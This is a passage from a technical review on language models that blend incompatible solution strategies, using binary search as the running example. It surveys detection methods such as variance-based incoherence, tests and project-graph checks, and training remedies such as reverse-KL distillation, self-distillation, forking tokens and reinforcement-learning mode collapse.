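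Valentin and colleagues call disagreement between programs *incoherence*. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from the AI company Anthropic's fellowship programme, use the word for something else. They divide a model's error into *bias*, which remains after averaging many attempts at the same question, and *variance*, which differs between attempts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

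If a model passes a software test with probability $p$, and a pass scores 1 and a failure 0, the squared bias is $(1-p)^2$ and the variance is $p(1-p)$. They add up to $1-p$, so the incoherence, which is the variance's share of that sum, is $p$. A model that always writes the same blend and so always fails the test has an incoherence of 0. If it writes that blend in one attempt out of ten and passes otherwise, its incoherence is 0.9, although the faulty program is the same.

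The researchers sampled at least 30 answers per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, on tasks that included science questions and software repair. When the models reasoned longer or took more actions, a larger share of their error came from variance. Because harder questions take longer, the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. That share was higher for attempts longer than the median than for shorter ones, at about the same accuracy. Model size had no consistent effect on it.

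Blending could explain this result, since a longer answer has more steps at which a model could change strategy. But a model that chose a new strategy for every attempt and kept to it could produce the same variance. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because it scored final results and did not check whether the steps within an answer belonged together. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the cause may instead lie in the questions, because a long argument may be able to justify more of the answer options than a short one.

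Another LessWrong post, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objected that readers would take "incoherence" in its everyday sense. One of the researchers replied that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise, and that they had not studied consistency within a single transcript. The current version of the paper uses the term "error-incoherence". *Latent Coherence* (2026) used the word in another sense, for disagreement among a model's own probability estimates, and found no clear link between such disagreement and longer reasoning.

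### Type checks and a few well-chosen tests

A detector that examines a single output can find a blend even if the model writes it every time. For code, the simplest such detector is a type checker, which verifies that values are the kind the code expects, such as numbers or text. It would accept all six binary search mixtures, because the three lines use only whole numbers and valid comparisons. *CodeTD* (2026) reports that about 78% of incorrect programs contain logical errors, which make a program do the wrong thing without crashing or breaking the language's rules. It concludes that static analysis tools, such as type checkers, are of little help.

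Running the mixtures works better, but the choice of tests matters. The table shows what happens when each one searches the list [1, 3, 5, 7]:

| `hi` starts at | Loop while | `hi` moves to | Find 5 | Find 3 | Find 7 | Find 4 | Find 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n − 1 | lo ≤ hi | mid | Correct | Correct | Correct | Endless loop | Correct |
| n − 1 | lo < hi | mid − 1 | Correct | Correct | Missed | Correct | Correct |
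| n − 1 | lo < hi | mid | Correct | Correct | Missed | Correct | Correct |
| n | lo ≤ hi | mid − 1 | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct | Crash |
| n | lo ≤ hi | mid | Correct | Correct | Correct | Endless loop | Crash |
| n | lo < hi | mid − 1 | Correct | Missed | Correct | Correct | Correct |

Searching for 5 catches none of the six mixtures. Searching for every number in the list catches only three, because the other three fail only when the target is absent. Together, the last four searches in the table catch all six, and no smaller set of searches on this list does. A shorter list is more efficient, since searching for 3, 5 and 7 in the one-element list [5] catches every mixture except the one in the last row.

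These tests need the right answer for each input, but a weaker rule is often enough. An endless loop or a crash is wrong whatever the answer should be. A simple scan of the list can show whether the target is there, so a second binary search isn't needed for comparison.

Some failures are also brief. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (2026) tested eight models on 301 programs for industrial controllers, which read inputs and update outputs in repeated cycles. The share of programs that ran correctly was 12 percentage points lower than the share that compiled. Checking the outputs only every fifth cycle missed 22% of 157 failures, mainly because some errors had disappeared by the next check.

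### Looking for parts of a project that don't match

In larger projects, two pieces of code can each be reasonable but make different assumptions. Mothukuri and Parizi (2026), in *The Patchwork Problem in LLM-Generated Code*, built a detector for such mismatches. It represents a project as eight graphs, or networks of linked items. One graph connects files to the code they import, and another connects functions to the functions they call. The others cover external packages, configuration settings, data fields (the *schema*), files and other resources, the order in which code runs, and web addresses with their access checks.

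The detector then looks for links that should exist but don't. For configuration, for example, it works in four steps:

1. Find every place where the code reads a setting that it needs in order to run.
2. Discard the places where the code can cope if the setting is missing.
3. Collect the settings that the project's configuration files declare.
4. Report every remaining setting that no file declares.

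No step requires a correct version of the program. The detector looks for eight kinds of failure, and the researchers tested it on code written for controlled tasks and on 43 existing projects that AI tools had written:

| Kind of failure | Example | Controlled tasks | Existing projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unresolved name | Code imports a name that the project doesn't define | 2 | 62 |
| Phantom internal function | A call doesn't match any function in the project | 3 | 177 |
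| Missing package | Code imports a package that the project doesn't list | 3 | 474 |
| Configuration | Code reads a setting that no file declares | 12 | 148 |
| Resources and return values | A function promises a result but sometimes returns none | 29 | 270 |
| Control flow | Code after a return statement can never run | 0 | 16 |
| Mismatch between files | One file supplies `username`, another reads `user_name` | 18 | 5 |
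| Security | One web address lacks the login check its neighbours have | 0 | 0 |

In the controlled tasks, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote code 336 times for ten open-source projects. The detector found 67 failures in 42 of the outputs. Type checkers found two of these failures, and tests and security scanners found none. The researchers had no independent count of all the failures in the code, so the share that the detector catches is unknown.

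The researchers confirmed by hand all 20 findings in the four smaller groups. For the two largest groups, which contain the other 47, they adjusted the detector until known types of false alarm disappeared, but no one has independently audited the results yet. The figures for existing projects need more caution because the detector assumes that a Python package has the same name in code and in the public registry, which is not always true. For instance, programs import PyYAML as `yaml`. Developers can also define settings on a server without declaring them in the project's files.

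The security check found nothing. Mothukuri and Parizi suggest that most of the existing projects apply login checks to the whole application instead of to each address. The rule is also strict, since it reports an unprotected address only if at least 90% of its group has the login check. A group therefore needs at least ten addresses before one omission can trigger a report.

Mismatches between files are the closest to blends, since `username` and `user_name` could each belong to a correct program. An invented package fails the first condition of the three-part test because no correct program could contain it. The detector finds only the conflicts its rules describe. The binary search mixtures would probably pass, because every name exists, every loop has an exit condition and every return value is a whole number. Their conflict is over what `hi` means, which none of the eight graphs records.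 A program verifier such as the one Dasdan used can detect this conflict, but only if someone first states what the search should return.

### Signals from the model itself

Text rarely comes with something like a list of declared settings to check against, so one option is to ask the model to judge its own work. When Qwen3-8B's final answer differed from an answer partway through its reasoning, Shen and Yao had it choose between the two. It chose the final answer more than 95% of the time. When only the earlier answer was right, it chose that answer in none of the cases on one benchmark and 7% on another. A model that changed strategy partway through might reject the result just as rarely.

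The model's uncertainty could provide another signal of a blend, much as an estimate that keeps changing can reveal an image between two modes. *How Language Models Fail* (2026) used uncertainty about individual tokens to predict wrong answers in 23 combinations of model and benchmark. In 14 of them, uncertainty in the early part of the answer gave better predictions than uncertainty across the whole answer, although many of these differences could be due to chance. In the other nine, predictions improved until the end of the answer. A change of strategy might cause a brief rise in uncertainty, but so might an unfamiliar word or a difficult calculation.

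### What a labelled test set would need

To measure how well any of these methods finds blends, researchers would need a collection of outputs with known labels. It should include at least four kinds:

- **Blends:** the output passes the three-part test.
- **Consistent correct answers:** the output follows one strategy and works.
- **Consistent wrong answers:** the output follows one strategy but contains an error.
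- **Working combinations:** the output borrows from two strategies and is still correct, like Bottenbruch's binary search.

The third kind distinguishes a blend detector from a general error detector, and the fourth prevents a detector from scoring well by flagging every change of style.

The labels would have to show which correct answers each part fits, because one label for the whole output can't show where two strategies meet. Li and colleagues' replay of search traces already does this for two search methods. Labelling ordinary reasoning is harder, though *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) comes close. It divides a small model's answers to competition maths problems into steps, uses Gemini 3 Pro to mark the invalid ones and has people check the labels. Errors often started early and continued through steps that made sense locally. But in a blend of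 two proofs, every step might be valid in one proof or the other, so each step would also need a label for its strategy.

Test tasks would need at least two incompatible solutions and a program that accepts any valid answer. To help rule out lack of skill, researchers could cue the model toward each solution and give it matched tasks with only one solution, like those in ParallelBench. They would also need access to the training data to tell new blends from copied ones.

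Finally, the results should be adjusted for how common blends are in practice, because a larger share of alarms is false when errors are rare, as with the filter for generated images. Suppose a detector catches 90% of blends and wrongly flags 5% of other programs. If half the programs in a test set are blends, about 95% of its alarms would be right. If only 0.8% are blends, the share of mixed programs that Ashik and colleagues found, about one alarm in eight would be right.

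## Tests of repair: changing the training or the sampling

A detector can reject a blend only after the model has written it, but developers can also try to prevent blends by changing how the model learns or samples. Some decoders for diffusion models do this by not filling linked positions at the same time. A model that writes one token at a time needs a different remedy, because its blends would come from the small probabilities it gives to tokens from the wrong strategy, or from steps at which its predictions no longer reflect the strategy it was using. Almost all studies of possible remedies measured accuracy and variety, which can improve for reasons unrelated to blending.

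### Copying a teacher with reverse KL

In distillation, a student model usually learns its teacher's token probabilities by minimising forward KL. Reverse KL should suppress leaks more strongly, because it penalises tokens that the student writes and the teacher almost never would. Suppose a binary search has already set `hi = len(A) - 1`, and the student gives 1% to the wrong loop test. The penalty depends on how sure the teacher is:

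| Teacher's probability for the wrong test | Forward KL (bits) | Reverse KL (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01% | 0.014 | 0.052 |
| 0.0001% | 0.014 | 0.119 |

Once the teacher is fairly sure, forward KL hardly changes, while reverse KL keeps rising.

The most direct measurement of output between modes comes from an artificial example by Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Knowledge Distillation Works in Generative Models*. Their data came from eight well-separated Gaussians, and the student was a single Gaussian. They trained it once on the data and once on samples from a selective teacher, which had learned four Gaussians but drew almost only from the one with the largest weight. Precision here is the average log-density of the student's outputs under the true distribution, and recall is the average log-density of the true data under the student. Higher is better for both:

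| Student learns from | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| The data | −20.26 | −2.64 |
| The selective teacher | −0.70 | −42.45 |

The first student put most of its probability in the empty region between modes. The second produced realistic outputs but missed most of the data. Both students used forward KL, so the improvement came from removing modes from the training examples, as it did when translation models learned from a teacher's translations. Cha and Cho report that language models with 135 million parameters also gained precision and lost recall. But text has no midpoint between two modes, so precision in that case measures general quality.

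In a larger experiment, a student trained with forward KL had lower cross-entropy (the average penalty on real text) than one trained with reverse KL, but this doesn't show which student produces more output between modes. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) distilled a teacher with 1.82 billion parameters into a student with 546 million. The student's cross-entropy was 2.42 with forward KL and 2.70 with reverse KL, so perplexity was about 32% higher with reverse KL. The paper recommends forward KL, which also takes slightly less compute. However, this cross-entropy is the recall score with its sign reversed, so a student that dropped one strategy would score badly even if it never wrote a blend.

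Shi, Matusevych and Nissim (2024), in *Choosy Babies Need One Coach*, chose reverse KL for a model with 58 million parameters to avoid averaging modes. Four basic versions trained with reverse KL averaged 60.9 on the benchmarks, and four trained with forward KL averaged 60.7. The benchmarks mostly involve classifying texts or choosing between given sentences, so they would not show a change in what the model writes.

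### When the teacher is unsure

Zucchet and Linderman examined how the divergence affects the student's entropy. They prove that when training with forward KL has converged,

$$H(\text{student}) = H(\text{teacher}) + D(\text{teacher} \,\|\, \text{student})$$

on average over all contexts. A student that can't match its teacher therefore ends up more uncertain than the teacher, by exactly the remaining mismatch. Likelihood training is a special case in which the data act as the teacher, so a trained model's average entropy should equal its training loss. The two were very close in two families of open models, OLMo 2 and Pythia. Zucchet and Linderman conclude that pretrained models tend to leak probability to text outside the data rather than become overconfident. The identity is about averages and doesn't show how much of the leaked probability goes to another strategy's tokens.

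Reverse KL usually lowers entropy. It has two parts, where $q$ is the student and $p$ the teacher:

$$D(q \,\|\, p) = -\sum_j q_j \log p_j - H(q)$$

The first part of reverse KL pushes the student towards tokens the teacher favours, and the second rewards the student for spreading its probability. The first part dominates when the teacher is nearly certain, but hardly depends on what the student does when the teacher gives similar probabilities to many tokens. Zucchet and Linderman prove that in the latter case reverse KL becomes equivalent to forward KL and also raises the student's entropy, so it loses its advantage. They did not see this rise on average in their language models, though they expect it in some contexts.

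The case where the teacher's distribution is flat may matter little for blends, because a good teacher's distribution is usually flat at steps where many continuations are acceptable and concentrated almost entirely on one token at steps where the strategy determines what comes next. At the latter steps, reverse KL fails to help only if the teacher's predictions have also stopped following the strategy.

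Developers often combine reverse KL with *on-policy* distillation, in which the student generates the training text and the teacher scores each token. The student is then corrected in contexts it produces itself, including those that follow its own mistakes, which never occur in teacher forcing. When Zucchet and Linderman varied the two choices separately, changing the divergence affected entropy two to three times as much as changing the source of the text.

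The usual combination costs variety. Jin, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, found that 18.5% of a teacher's tokens came from high-entropy predictions, compared with 6.8% of its student's. They kept reverse KL everywhere and added forward KL wherever the teacher's entropy passed a threshold, which was the case for about 15 to 20% of tokens. Averaged over six maths benchmarks, the change had these effects:

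| Student | Accuracy per attempt | At least one correct answer in eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | +1.2 points | +1.4 points |
| 1.7 billion parameters | +1.0 points | +2.4 points |
| 4 billion parameters | +1.8 points | +5.1 points |

One comparison by Jin and colleagues provides a hint, although they did not look for blends. If forward KL caused many blends, replacing it with reverse KL should clearly raise accuracy. With on-policy text in both cases, the 1.7-billion-parameter student scored 67.2% on MATH500 with forward KL and 67.8% with reverse KL. On the 2024 AIME, a hard school competition, forward KL was slightly ahead. Either blends were rare in these solutions or changing the divergence did little to remove them.

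### Forks and locks in code

*Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) divides the positions in a program into two kinds. At a *fork*, several continuations are good and may lead to different solutions. At a *lock*, only one or very few tokens fit, but the model still gives many wrong ones a little probability. In the binary search, the line that first sets `hi` is a fork, and the loop test and the later update of `hi` are locks.

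A single temperature can't suit both. Suppose a model starts a hard problem with its usual approach 80% of the time and with a rarer one 20% of the time, and only the rarer one works. The program also has 50 locks, with a 1% leak at each:

| Temperature | Takes the rarer approach | Passes all 50 locks | Solves the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6% | 99% | 6% |
| 1 | 20% | 61% | 12% |
| 1.5 | 28% | 10% | 3% |

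No single temperature raises the last figure above about 13%. A temperature of 1.5 at the fork and 0.5 at the locks would give 28%, but an ordinary sampler uses the same temperature throughout.

Zhang and colleagues change the model instead. They have it write one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems, at a chosen temperature and with unlikely tokens discarded. They then train the model on these solutions without checking whether any of them work. If $p$ is the model's original distribution at some position, $T$ the temperature and $S$ the set of tokens the sampler keeps, the new training target is

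$$q(v) = \frac{p(v)^{1/T}}{\sum_{u \in S} p(u)^{1/T}} \quad \text{for } v \in S$$

and zero for every other token. Here is what a perfect fit to that target would do at three positions, with a temperature of 1.5, top-k at 10 and nucleus sampling at 0.8:

| Position | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Lock | 97% for the right token, 0.1% for each of 30 wrong ones | 100% for the right token |
| Fork | 60%, 25% and 10% for three good tokens, 0.1% for each of 50 wrong ones | 54%, 30% and 16% for the three good tokens |
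| Lock after the model has partly lost track of its strategy | 80% for the right token, 20% for the other strategy's | 72% for the right token, 28% for the other strategy's |

The first two rows show the intended effect. The small probabilities of wrong options disappear at locks, and the probabilities of good options become more even at forks. In the third row, the method makes a blend more likely because the sampler can't distinguish a fork from a lock whose answer the model has only partly retained.

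On LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems, the method raised the accuracy of Qwen3-30B-Instruct from 42.4% to 55.3%. On the hard problems, the chance that at least one of five attempts works rose from 31.1% to 54.1%. Five other models gained between 2.1 and 7.5 points in overall accuracy. Changing only the temperature of the original Qwen model produced accuracies from 41.3% to 43.5%.

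Zhang and colleagues also generated training text at a temperature of 2 without discarding any tokens, and the result complicates the explanation. About 62% of the outputs contained no usable code, yet training on this text still raised accuracy to 48.1%. Because nothing was discarded, a model that fit the text perfectly would only match the original model at a higher temperature, which a developer can set without training. Some of the gain therefore probably comes from an imperfect fit to the samples, or from how the new model interacts with the sampling settings used in the test.

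The benchmark records whether a program passes its tests, and the researchers did not sort the failures. The wrong tokens at a lock may belong to another strategy or to no correct program, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from fewer blends and how much from fewer ordinary mistakes. Sorting the output for a task like binary search, where every mixture is known, would show how much each contributes.

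### Separate opening tokens for separate strategies

Setting a model's strategy from the first token can make it less likely to mix strategies later. Mode-conditioning states the strategy in the prompt, but it needs training examples already sorted by strategy. *Training Large Language Models To Reason In Parallel With Global Forking Tokens* (Jia, Wang and Kasiviswanathan, 2025) presents *set-supervised fine-tuning*, in which the training procedure does the sorting.

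The researchers reserved six opening tokens and collected four worked solutions to each of 1,000 questions, mostly from different teacher models. Each training step has three parts:

1. Compute the model's average penalty on each solution after each opening token.
2. Match every solution to a different opening token so that the total penalty is as low as possible.
3. Train the model on the matched pairs.

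Suppose there are two tokens and two solutions. After the first token, the penalties are 0.9 for solution A and 1.0 for solution B. After the second token, they are 0.8 and 1.2. Both tokens have a lower penalty with A, but they can't share it. Matching the first token to B and the second to A gives a total penalty of 1.8, while the alternative gives 2.1, so the first token gets B. Training then lowers the penalties for the chosen pairs, so similar solutions tend to get the same token on later questions. Jia and colleagues compute the penalties from only the first 1,000 tokens of each solution, which adds little to the training time.

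They applied the method to Qwen2.5-32B and measured accuracy on single attempts:

| Training data and method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| One teacher's solutions | 57.8% | 48.8% | 34.1% |
| Four solutions per question, ordinary training | 58.2% | 52.0% | 32.3% |
| Four solutions per question, random matching | 61.8% | 55.1% | 35.3% |
| Four solutions per question, best matching | 64.1% | 58.1% | 38.9% |

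The opening tokens led to solutions of clearly different lengths and sometimes different accuracy with the best matching, but the choice of token made almost no difference with random matching.

Separating the strategies explains only part of the gain. Random matching scored about three points higher than ordinary training on all three tests, even though ordinary training also paired solutions with opening tokens at random. The method itself can therefore account for only the remaining two to four points. In a second experiment, on code, random matching did slightly worse than ordinary training, and the best matching did five points better.

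Jia and colleagues suggest that ordinary training can corrupt separate ways of reasoning "by merging together", which would be blending. They measured accuracy and solution length but did not check whether any solution mixed two approaches. If mixing did much damage, ordinary training on four solutions should do clearly worse than training on one teacher's solutions. But it did better on both AIME tests and slightly worse on LiveCodeBench.

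The model still has to choose an opening token for each new question. Jia and colleagues trained this choice separately by rewarding tokens that led to correct answers. Accuracy on LiveCodeBench rose from 38.9% to 42.1%, while the AIME scores rose by less than one point. Because this stage trains only the choice of token, it doesn't directly push the solutions towards one style. Seed-conditioning also puts extra tokens before the answer, but these are random strings that don't correspond to strategies.

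### Rewarding only answers that work

In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, the model writes complete answers, a program checks them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. A binary search that mixes two conventions and fails the tests gets no reward, even if each line looks plausible on its own. In principle, this is the most direct remedy for blends that fail their tests, but a blend that passes weak tests would still get the full reward.

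The reward is the same for every correct answer, so a model that always writes the closed binary search scores as well as one that writes both versions. Training also tends to widen an existing preference. In a simplified model with one adjustable score per possible answer, following the gradient of the average reward changes the ratio between two correct answers as follows:

$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \frac{p_1}{p_2} = (p_1 - p_2)(1 - r)$$

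Here $r$ is the share of outputs that are correct. The more common answer's share of the correct outputs grows as long as the model makes mistakes. Suppose that at the start 40% of a model's outputs are closed searches, 20% are half-open ones and 40% are the same broken program. By the time 99% of its outputs work, the closed version makes up 89% of the correct ones, up from 67%.

*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports a similar "winner-take-all" effect in real training. The Qwen2.5-Math models solve problems either by writing code or by reasoning in ordinary language. During reinforcement learning they gradually stopped using code, which had been the less accurate method at the start. Ordinary language may have been the better method on average, but the models would do worse on problems that only code could solve.

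Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model, with a weight $\beta$. Ideally, the result would be the original model with all its wrong answers removed and the proportions of its correct answers unchanged. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why training can miss this target when the network can't represent it exactly. Training then compares the models it can reach, and the best one minimises

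$$D(\text{new} \,\|\, \text{original}) - \frac{\text{share of valid answers}}{\beta}$$

Suppose training can reach two models. The first keeps both strategies, gives valid answers 98% of the time and is 0.1 nats from the original model. The second keeps only one strategy, gives valid answers 99% of the time and is 0.7 nats from the original. The second scores higher on the training objective when $\beta$ is below about 0.017, so a gain of one percentage point in validity is then enough to make training drop a strategy.

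A model that sometimes mixes two strategies can make fewer errors after reinforcement learning either by keeping them apart or by giving one up, which leaves nothing to mix. A fall in errors therefore doesn't show that the model has learned to keep them separate. To test that, a researcher would need to cue the model towards the rarer strategy and check whether those answers had also become more consistent.

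The standard penalty is a reverse KL, which does little to protect rare answers. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) notes that forward KL would cover all the correct modes but requires samples from the ideal distribution, which nobody has. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares several penalties in a controlled setting. Its own penalty, CoKL, preserved more of the different correct answers at a similar level of correctness, while the others either reduced correctness or let the model drift further from the original mix of correct answers. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to the objective itself and proposes rescaling rewards so that common answers count for less. These papers measure correctness and coverage of the correct answers, but they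 do not count any blends separately from other incorrect outputs.

### Asking for several answers at once

Another way to preserve variety is to reward a set of answers. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write three different answers in one response. They rewarded the model for the number of correct answers and added a reward for making the answers distinct. They compared this model with one they had trained on single answers and sampled three times.

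On MBPP, the set of short Python tasks, the results were better in every respect:

| | Trained on single answers | Trained on sets of three |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs out of three | 0.98 | 1.35 |
| Different programs out of three | 2.09 | 2.98 |
| Accuracy of one answer | 29% | 49% |
| Tokens for all three | 512 | 235 |

On a medical test where several diagnoses can fit a patient's symptoms, the model covered more of the accepted diagnoses, but its first answer was right less often (42%, down from 50%). On questions with missing information, it also covered more of the accepted answers, and its first-answer accuracy stayed at 19%.

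The programs counted as different if their syntax trees differed, so a small rewrite of one method could pass as a second solution. Because the model wrote the programs in the same text, it could also copy a line into the second that fits only the first, a risk that separate samples don't have. The higher accuracy suggests that this didn't happen often enough to cancel the benefits, but Puri and colleagues did not check the faulty programs for copied lines.

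### Must a generator choose between variety and validity?

Reinforcement learning and reverse KL tended to reduce variety, but self-distillation on code and the addition of forward KL at uncertain tokens raised both accuracy and the chance of success over several attempts. A cost is therefore not inevitable in practice. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, prove that under certain assumptions a generator can't cover every valid answer without also producing invalid ones. In their setting, a *language* is an infinite set of valid texts. The generator knows a list of candidate languages, possibly an infinite one, but not which candidate is the true one. It learns from random valid examples and never sees an invalid text labelled as such. They define two goals:

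- **Consistency:** with enough examples, the generator produces only valid new texts.
- **Breadth:** with enough examples, it can produce every valid text it hasn't yet seen.

A generator can achieve consistency for every such list, but for many infinite lists it can't achieve both consistency and breadth. Suppose the texts are whole numbers. In one candidate language, every number is valid. In each of the others, the valid numbers are all the even ones and the odd ones up to some limit. Suppose the largest odd number the generator has seen is 99. If it produces 101, it may be wrong, because the limit could be 99. If it avoids odd numbers above 99, it may leave out infinitely many valid numbers. More examples may include larger odd numbers, but the same problem then arises above the largest of those. The generator can always avoid errors by producing only even numbers, but then it gives up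 breadth.

The theorem applies when no procedure can eventually identify the true language from valid examples. The original proof also assumes that a program can determine whether the generator can produce a given text. Kalavasis and colleagues show that this holds for models that write one token at a time, and later work removed the assumption.

The result has limited relevance to blends. A blend is one kind of invalid text, but the theorem doesn't imply that the invalid texts will be blends. It also gives no error rate. A generator fails the consistency test if it can produce even one invalid text, however improbable. An ordinary language model gives every token some probability, so it would fail even if it wrote only one broken program in a billion.

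The theorem also doesn't apply to many of the tasks in which researchers have studied blends. If the list of candidate languages is finite, valid examples are eventually enough to identify the true one, and both goals are possible. A learner that only has to find out which of the eight binary searches are valid has finitely many possibilities. Li and colleagues' model, with its two search methods, came close to achieving both goals at once.

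Kalavasis and colleagues prove that labelled invalid examples also remove the obstacle, making consistency and breadth both possible for every list of candidates the theorem covers. In the example with whole numbers, a single label marking an odd number as invalid would rule out the language that contains every number and leave a finite set of possible limits. Failed attempts in reinforcement learning provide labels of this kind, but only for texts the model writes. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why such training so often reduces variety. A more likely cause is a reward that is equal for all correct answers, combined with a network that can't fit the ideal mix exactly.
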